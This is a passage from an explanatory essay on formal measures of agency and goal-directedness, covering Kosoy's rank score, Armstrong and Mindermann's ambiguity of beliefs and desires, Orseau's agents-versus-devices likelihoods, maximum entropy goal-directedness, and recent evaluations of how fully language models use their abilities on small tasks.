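The first repair isn't enough. In a second counterexample from the comments, the agent has two buttons, and a light shows green or red. Both utility functions depend on k, the number of green lights before the first red one. U₁ is 1 − 2^−k and U₂ is 1 − 3^−k, and both equal 1 if the light is always green. With a suitable prior, always pressing the button that probably gives green is optimal for both functions. But they are not locally equivalent, because matching them after n green lights in a row would require α to be 1.5^n, which is different for every n.

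This ambiguity would matter to an AI that acts for the agent. Suppose there has been one green light, and the AI can either guarantee exactly one more or take a gamble with a 60% chance of endless green and a 40% chance of red straight away. With U₁, the gamble is worth 0.8 and the guarantee 0.75. With U₂, the gamble is worth 0.87 and the guarantee 0.89. The right choice depends on which function we use, and we can't determine the function from the agent's habit of pressing the green button.

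However, the agent in this example is very simple, so its agency score is low. Kosoy was mainly interested in agents with infinite scores. Nobody in the discussion found an uncomputable policy that gives the same result, though the commenter suspected that one exists.

### Beliefs or desires

Kosoy's conjecture assumes that we know the prior. If we also have to infer beliefs, there is another source of ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker game. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice has two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. There are 990 possible pairs of unseen cards, so the chance that he holds those two would be about 0.1% if we knew nothing else. Alice calls, even though Bob has been betting very confidently.

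Alice may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but Alice is rational in both cases, given what she believes. So we can't infer which goal she has from her behaviour, even if we assume she is good at getting what she wants.

In practice, we could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. But however long we watch, we can't distinguish between some combinations of beliefs and utilities. The walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, whatever the weather, 10 to staying dry without one, and 0 to getting wet. If we halve the probability of rain to 0.3, we can compensate by doubling all the utilities for rainy days. The probability of dry weather rises from 0.4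 to 0.7, so we multiply the utilities for dry days by 4/7. Taking the umbrella is still worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.86 = 5, and leaving it is still worth 0.7 × 5.71 = 4.

Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, which haven't changed, so every other option also keeps its expected utility. If both walkers then hear a weather forecast and judge its reliability in the same way, their rankings still agree. The second walker cares more about what happens on rainy days. A complexity penalty may favour one of the two descriptions, but probably not by much, since the factors 2 and 4/7 take only a few bits to state.

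### The order of better policies

Two utility functions give an agent the same intelligence score if the same policies do at least as well as the agent under both, even if the functions rank those policies differently.

For a perfect agent, this group may contain only its own policy. In the ten-turn example, an agent that always turns right might want as many right turns as possible, or might want its first left turn to come as late as possible. It scores 10 bits on either goal. Now suppose an AI takes over and the route has changed, so the AI must turn left either at the first fork or at both of the last two. Turning left at the start is better for the first goal, since it leaves nine right turns instead of eight. The two left turns at the end are better for the second.

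For an imperfect agent, the group contains all possible improvements, and an AI meant to do better than the agent has to choose among them. Kosoy describes a dilemma. We can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only if the agent's score is very high, but an agent with an unlimited score leaves nothing to improve. A lower score leaves room for improvement, but errors in the inferred goal may outweigh the gains from better optimization. She proposes giving the AI an advantage that the agent lacks, such as more observations, more available actions or faster computing. This makes improvement possible, but it also puts the AI in situations where goals that fitted the agent equally well may conflict.

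### Happiness as a chemical

The goals a person's behaviour serves can also differ from what they would want after careful thought. A reader of a PreDCA summary gave an example with two utility functions. The first measures happiness by certain chemical states in the brain. The second measures what people would value if they were much wiser, and putting every brain in a vat of pleasant chemicals would not score well on it. The first is probably simpler, and the average person's behaviour serves both about equally well, since ordinary life offers few ways to get one without the other. PreDCA's formula would therefore favour the first, making it 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable if it is 100 bits simpler.

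One possible reply is that a policy covers situations that never arise, so if people would refuse the vat, their policies already contain evidence against the chemical version. But expected utility weights each situation by its probability. If the prior gives the offer a one-in-a-million chance, refusing it lowers expected utility by at most a millionth of the utility range. This hardly lowers the standard that other policies have to meet, so the person probably still scores nearly as well for chemical happiness.

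Kosoy responds to the more general claim that people have no utility function by pointing out that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and often stop once we learn about it. This suggests that stable preferences lie behind the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the opposite lesson from people who change their minds about the Allais paradox, because a person's verdict may depend on which argument they heard and how it was presented. If different arguments would lead the same person to different conclusions, there may be no single set of reflective preferences for a measure to find.

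### Defining intelligence before goals

All these methods infer intelligence and goals together, or assume one in order to find the other. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, suggests first defining intelligence as the tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal, such as acquiring energy, and then comparing equally intelligent agents and looking for the remaining differences. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both harness the energy of stars, and would differ only later, when one made paperclips and the other made staples.

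For example, suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, one with a single exit and one with ten, and then leaves through an exit. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a utility for each exit at random between 0 and 1. The best exit is worth 0.5 on average in the first room and 10/11, or about 0.91, in the second. Choosing the second room is therefore a sign of intelligence even when we don't know what the agent wants, and we can learn about its goal from the exit it takes.

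To separate goals from intelligence more formally, the post uses value functions, which say how good it is to be in each state. For a state s,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ t(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where t gives the probability of each next state s′. Suppose an agent starts at a fork and stays forever in whichever of two places it enters, left or right. We can give left and right any values we like, such as 3 and 5, but the value of the fork must then be 5. Left and right are free parameters, so we can read them as the agent's goal. The value of the fork follows from them, and in a larger maze, a wrong value at a junction could make the agent wander about uselessly.

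This method works less well if the agent can return to earlier states. If it can walk freely between left and right, the equation gives both places the same value, so we can't infer a preference from the values even if the agent always ends up on the right.

The definition avoids circularity in the sense that it doesn't refer to the goal of the agent we are measuring. It does refer to goals in general, because convergent instrumental goals are the things that agents with nearly any utility function would pursue. But we can measure how much energy an agent collects without knowing what the energy is for.

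A claim about "nearly any" goal needs a distribution over goals to have a meaning. In the example with two rooms, we assigned utilities to the exits separately. If all ten exits of the second room lead to the same street and we assign a single utility to the street, both rooms are worth 0.5. The post accepts this difficulty. A random goal stated in terms of quantum mechanics may look very peculiar in terms of Newtonian physics, and vice versa.

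The definition can also penalize agents for wanting unusual things. An agent that wants the single exit goes straight to the first room and gets what it wants, but scores 0.5. The post's examples are very impatient agents and an agent that wants to die as quickly as possible. In tasks with nothing useful to gather, the definition doesn't distinguish between agents. Every string in the ten-turn example leaves the same choices open at the next fork, so all 1,024 strings would score the same. A commenter made a similar point about answering a single question.

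The second step also brings back some of the old ambiguity. An agent that collects energy may want to use it later or may like having it, and we can't tell which until it spends the energy. Even then, an agent that makes paperclips could want paperclips, or it could want the exact sequence of events that took place. A planner that gathers resources to minimise its reward also fits the behaviour, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann. To exclude these readings, we still have to assume that goals are simple and that agents try to achieve them.

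One discussion in the comments was about agents made of a goal module and a separate planner. If we could replace only the goal, we could test whether the planner is equally good at making staples. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest something similar for Alice. One program for her estimates Bob's hand from the cards and calls if she will probably win, while the other estimates it from his behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. We could tell which Alice we have by reading her program if we knew what its variables stood for, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

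## Probability models of goal-directed behaviour

The PreDCA formula treats 1/p as a likelihood, although it isn't one. To get a real likelihood, we can assume that an agent pursues a goal but makes mistakes, and work out how probable this makes each of its actions. We then compare these probabilities with those from a model in which the agent has no goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when this helps us predict what it does. He calls this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies it to three cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature"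 are about equally simple. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal of winning at Go than by its mechanism, because a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into Bayes's rule. A device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by its utility function. For actions y and observations x, the two likelihoods are

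M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × P(y | x, d) and M_g(y | x) = Σ w_U × P(y | x, U),

where the first sum runs over devices d, the second runs over utility functions U, and the weights w in each sum add up to 1. If we start with even odds,

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To calculate P(y | x, U), Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They treat all values of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. With two actions, one of them best, an agent that chooses the best action k times out of T then has a likelihood of

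1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k turns out of T.

In the ten-turn example, RRRRRRRRRL has a likelihood of 1/(11 × 10) = 1/110 under the right-turn goal, which is 9.3 times its likelihood of 1/1,024 under random play, a difference of 3.2 bits. The likelihood under the goal is proper because each of the eleven possible totals has a probability of 1/11, divided equally among the strings with that total.

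But this doesn't make the system an agent. The system has nothing to observe in the ten-turn example, so the simplest device turns right with some fixed, unknown probability. If all values of that probability are equally likely, the device also gives the string a likelihood of 1/110, and the probability that the system is an agent stays at 50%. "It wants to turn right but makes mistakes" and "it tends to turn right" make the same predictions here. To distinguish them, we need a task in which the same goal requires different actions in different places.

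Orseau and colleagues use a maze with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative base-2 logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better description.

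| Behaviour | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 moves | 26.0 | 54.1 | A few in a billion |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Takes 66 moves to a balloon 36 moves away | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Under one in ten million |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Nearly 100% |
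| Moves at random for 100 moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

(For the wall-follower, the published likelihoods and the published probability don't quite agree, but the system is clearly a device on both.)

The system that took 66 moves still counts as an agent, because a device that only reacts to the next cell would be unlikely to find that balloon at all. The system that changed its mind counts as an agent only because the model allows the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If we assume a single goal throughout, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the device description takes fewer.

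The random mover is a more worrying case. Both descriptions of its 100 moves take more than the 200 bits needed to guess each move uniformly. Bayes's rule still gives the device a probability of 92%, because the only alternative is an agent with one of four goals. A description can therefore have a high posterior probability and still predict the moves worse than guessing.

*Agents and Devices* tests the method only in small gridworlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. The general version would include every computable device, weighted by a simplicity prior. But a device's program can contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, any agent can be redescribed as a device whose program is about 1,000 bits longer than the agent's goal, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed about 1,000 bits. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing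 devices for computing time, but agents' planning would not be penalized, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, which seems rather arbitrary.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave out the devices in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it noisily pursues U than by guessing uniformly.

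Entropy is a measure of randomness. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single choice, it gives action a the probability

π_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β sets the noise level. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best one. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If β is negative, the policy prefers bad actions.

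With several choices in a row, we replace EU(a) with a value that takes the noise in later choices into account:

Q_t(a) = E[U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(b))].

As β grows, the logarithmic term approaches the value of the best next action, as in ordinary planning. We calculate Q backwards, starting from the last step.

The measure is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ log₂(N_t × π_β(a_t))],

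where N_t is the number of actions available at step t and the average is over the histories that the agent's own policy π produces. Since uniform guessing gives each action a probability of 1/N_t, the logarithm is the number of bits by which the noisy policy predicts better. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give numbers about 31% smaller.)

The first example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. At the best value of β, the noisy policy also does so 80% of the time. This mouse scores 0.28 bits, and one that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

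To find the best β in general, we compare the agent's expected utility with that of the noisy policy. If the agent does better, we raise β, and if it does worse, we lower it. The predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure can't get stuck on a lower one. For nine right turns out of ten, it starts at β = 0, where the noisy policy averages five right turns, and raises β to ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where it averages nine. The probability of turning right is then 0.9 at each fork, and

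MEG = 10 + 9 log₂ 0.9 + log₂ 0.1 = 5.3 bits.

### Why the rank score is higher

Kosoy's score for the same agent is 6.54 bits. MEG measures how well the noisy policy predicts the agent's ten actual choices, while Kosoy's score counts the strings of choices that do at least as well as the agent's.

For an agent that does better than average in a deterministic task like this one, MEG is provably never higher than the rank score. When β is positive, the noisy policy gives each of the 11 strings with at least nine right turns a probability at least as high as that of the agent's own string. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the agent's string has a probability of at most 1/11, and MEG is at most log₂(1,024/11), which is the rank score. The actual probability of the agent's string is only 0.039, because the noisy policy makes ten right turns 35% of the time and eight or fewer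 26% of the time.

If we change the goal to "make at least nine right turns", MEG rises to 6.54 bits. The most random policy that always succeeds picks uniformly among the 11 strings that meet the goal, so the agent's string has a probability of 1/11. The rank score therefore equals the MEG of an agent whose goal was to do at least as well as it did. This is generous, because we set the target after seeing the result.

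The relative gap between the two scores is smaller in longer tasks. For 90 right turns out of 100, MEG is 53.1 bits and the rank score is 55.9, and for 900 out of 1,000 they are 531 and about 535.

MEG has a milder version of the same fault. For any fixed β, the probabilities of all 1,024 strings add up to 1, but MEG uses the best β for each string, so 2^MEG, treated as a likelihood ratio, averages 4.66 over the strings instead of 1. This is about as bad as the 4.76 for 1/p. Dividing by the average subtracts 2.2 bits and leaves 3.1, close to the 3.2 bits that Orseau and colleagues' average over ε gives. Nine right turns therefore multiply the odds of the right-turn goal against random play by about nine. Uncorrected MEG gives a factor of 40, and the rank score gives 93.

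### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to U or multiply U by any nonzero number. It is zero for an agent that chooses uniformly at random. An agent reaches the maximum, which is the sum of log₂ N_t over all the choices, if it always takes the uniquely best action.

An agent that always takes the uniquely worst action also reaches the maximum score, because the score is the same for U and −U. For example, ten left turns score 10 bits for the goal of turning right, while Kosoy's score for them is 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be negative whenever the agent does worse than random play, as in Alexander and Hutter's signed measure.

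They also prove that MEG is zero if the agent can't affect U. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses every action with equal probability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object with the example of a mouse in a maze that has no cheese. Every policy is optimal there, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese, and zero is both the lowest and the highest possible score. This is a good reason not to read a score of zero as proof that the mouse doesn't want cheese. But zero is the right score if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because the mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

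### Searching for the goal

If we don't know the utility function U, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and keep the highest result. MacDermott and colleagues exclude contrived utility functions by choosing which variables U may depend on and leaving out the agent's own actions, instead of penalising complicated goals. For the mouse, U might depend only on whether it gets the cheese. We then have only three kinds of utility function to try: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

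The score depends heavily on which variables U can use. If U can depend on the whole string in the ten-turn example, every fixed string scores 10 bits. If U can depend only on the total number of right turns, our agent's best goal is "exactly nine", which scores 6.7 bits. Under that restriction a random string averages 2.7 bits, compared with 0.8 when we fix the right-turn goal in advance. Kosoy's complexity penalty is meant to remove this kind of gain.

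Without a penalty, the search favours narrow goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish wanting this piece of cheese from wanting any cheese, or from wanting to stop being hungry. Our agent scores 5.3 bits for "as many as possible", 6.5 for "at least nine" and 6.7 for "exactly nine". The scores rise as the goals fit the result more tightly, so we can't conclude from them that the agent wanted to stop at nine.

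One theorem concerns goals far in the future. Suppose an agent's actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. We can then turn any utility function for next week into one for tomorrow by giving each of tomorrow's states the expected utility it leads to. A search over goals for tomorrow therefore covers all the goals for next week, and its maximum is at least as high. This means we don't have to look far ahead to find evidence of a long-term goal, but we also can't use MEG to determine whether an agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

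### A cliff in the wind

MacDermott and colleagues test both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 in the top right corner, −10 on the cliff between the two corners and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square closer to the cliff than it intended. For the version with an unknown goal, they represent U with a small neural network and adjust it together with β. This optimisation can get stuck below the true maximum.

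In one experiment they enlarge the goal region and measure an optimal policy for each size. The table gives their results in bits.

| Size of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 51.1 |

They conclude that known-utility MEG falls as the task gets easier, which is true apart from a small rise at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the true one does. In the first row, the search finds a lower score than the true utility function gives, so it probably got stuck before reaching the maximum.

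The other experiment uses policies that follow the optimal route but deviate from it at random with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, the known-utility score is 3.5 bits and the unknown-utility score is 37.7. At ε = 0.5, the scores are 0.3 and 4.2, and at ε = 0.9 both are close to zero.

The result for ε = 0.1 is a problem for inferring goals this way. The policy was built to pursue the environment's reward with occasional mistakes, but a different utility function predicts it 34 bits better than that reward does. This is probably because MEG's noisy policies avoid serious mistakes near the cliff, while the ε = 0.1 policy makes mistakes as often there as anywhere else. Matching its low expected utility requires a small β, which makes the noisy policy nearly random everywhere. The search can then improve the prediction by changing U.

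### Mistakes that aren't noise

The ten-turn example shows the same effect. Suppose a right turn at the tenth fork is worth 100 and the other nine are still worth 1 each. Our agent misses the tenth turn, so its MEG falls from 5.3 bits to 0.7. The fitted β is negative, which means the best-fitting noisy policy is slightly biased towards low utility. Kosoy's score falls to 1.0 bit. The likelihood in *Agents and Devices* still gives 3.2 bits because it doesn't depend on the size of mistakes.

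Which of these is right depends on why the agent turned left. If it knew what the tenth fork was worth, its choice is strong evidence that it doesn't want this U. If it has a blind spot, like a chess player who overlooks knights, the mistake is no evidence about its goal. Both noise models also treat repeated mistakes as independent. Suppose the agent goes through the ten forks a hundred times and always turns left at the tenth. The hypothesis that it wants right turns but slips 10% of the time predicts its choices 531 bits better than guessing, while the hypothesis that it turns right except at the tenth fork predicts them nearly 1,000 bits better.

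Armstrong and Mindermann's objection therefore still applies. A noise model is an assumption about the planner, and a proper likelihood doesn't make it true.

### Levers, boundaries and beliefs

The score also depends on how we describe the actions, because adding a lever changes what counts as a uniform choice. An agent that makes ten turns, nine of them to the right, has a MEG of 5.3 bits. If we add a second left lever that the agent never uses, the MEG for the same ten turns rises to 10.2 bits. If the new lever turns the agent right instead, the MEG for those turns falls to 2.2 bits, because the noisy policy divides its probability between two equally good levers.

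*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. It says that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices, which together make up a reference frame: where we draw the system's boundary, which variables we use to decide whether it causes its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. In one example, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, we can treat a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In another, we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so.

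Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. If we describe our agent's actions as turns instead of levers, it scores 5.3 bits however many levers it has. That is a good reason to group actions by their effects, although we have to know which effects matter.

The environment can change the score too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first action can have very different scores if that action takes them to different places. An agent that ends up in an empty room, for example, has no chance to show what it wants. In principle, we could test both agents in both places, but MEG as defined covers only the situations that the agent reaches.

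The beliefs we attribute to the system are another choice. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call a system interpretable as an agent if its behaviour maximises the probability of some goal event in some environment, which needn't be the real one. They show that every system meets this definition, if only trivially. For example, any behaviour is optimal if we suppose the system believes it is certain to succeed whatever it does. Some goals and beliefs make only one policy optimal, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some goal and beliefs. A policy that randomises never is, because if it is optimal, so is one of the policies it mixes. Finding a goal and beliefs that explain a system perfectly is therefore no evidence that it is an agent. We need to compare that explanation with others, which requires well-defined classes of agents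 and non-agents, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) observes about a related approach.

The calculation is harder with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a maze, each watching the other and competing for the same cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict one mouse, we have to model what it believes about the other, including what the other believes about it, and the computation required by known methods grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness only measures how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't an objective property of the system. Dennett's view already accepts much of this. The fit can still be a matter of fact once we have chosen the model and the variables.

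### Goal-directedness in language models

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative, because its text is also its action. Two experiments on language models instead use small tasks with the goal stated in the prompt. They compare the model with random or optimal policies and don't calculate a likelihood.

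The difficulty with such comparisons is that a model may fail because it isn't able to succeed or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R is the model's average result and R_able is the result it should get if it used its abilities fully. This is a reward score with random play at zero, except that the top of the scale is the model's own best and not the best possible.

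In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find R_able, Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors of this size to the true heights and pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model then scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

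None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 clearly used its full abilities on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure more often, and built the towers anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring its performance up to its full abilities.

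The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something stable. The ratio also differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers of similar height, but the two leading models had very high ratios because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. A low ratio doesn't have to mean a lack of effort, since a model trained to keep its answers short could be pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower.

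A model may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to walk to a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% in mazes 7 squares wide to 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference. But a useless key distracted the model, which picked the key up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its wrong moves towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games.

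Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many failures may come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of these matches could be chance, because in open parts of a maze two of the four possible moves are often equally good. They also found that changing a single layer's activity at the places they had read from didn't change the model's moves. The reconstruction may therefore show what information the model contains without showing what it uses to choose a move.

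This kind of explanation assumes that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a language model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that, like MEG, relies on prediction. The researchers ask a model many questions about each of many cases, then try to represent its belief about each case with a single number. That number should be enough to reconstruct most of the model's answers if the model acts as if it has beliefs, but not if its answers are inconsistent.
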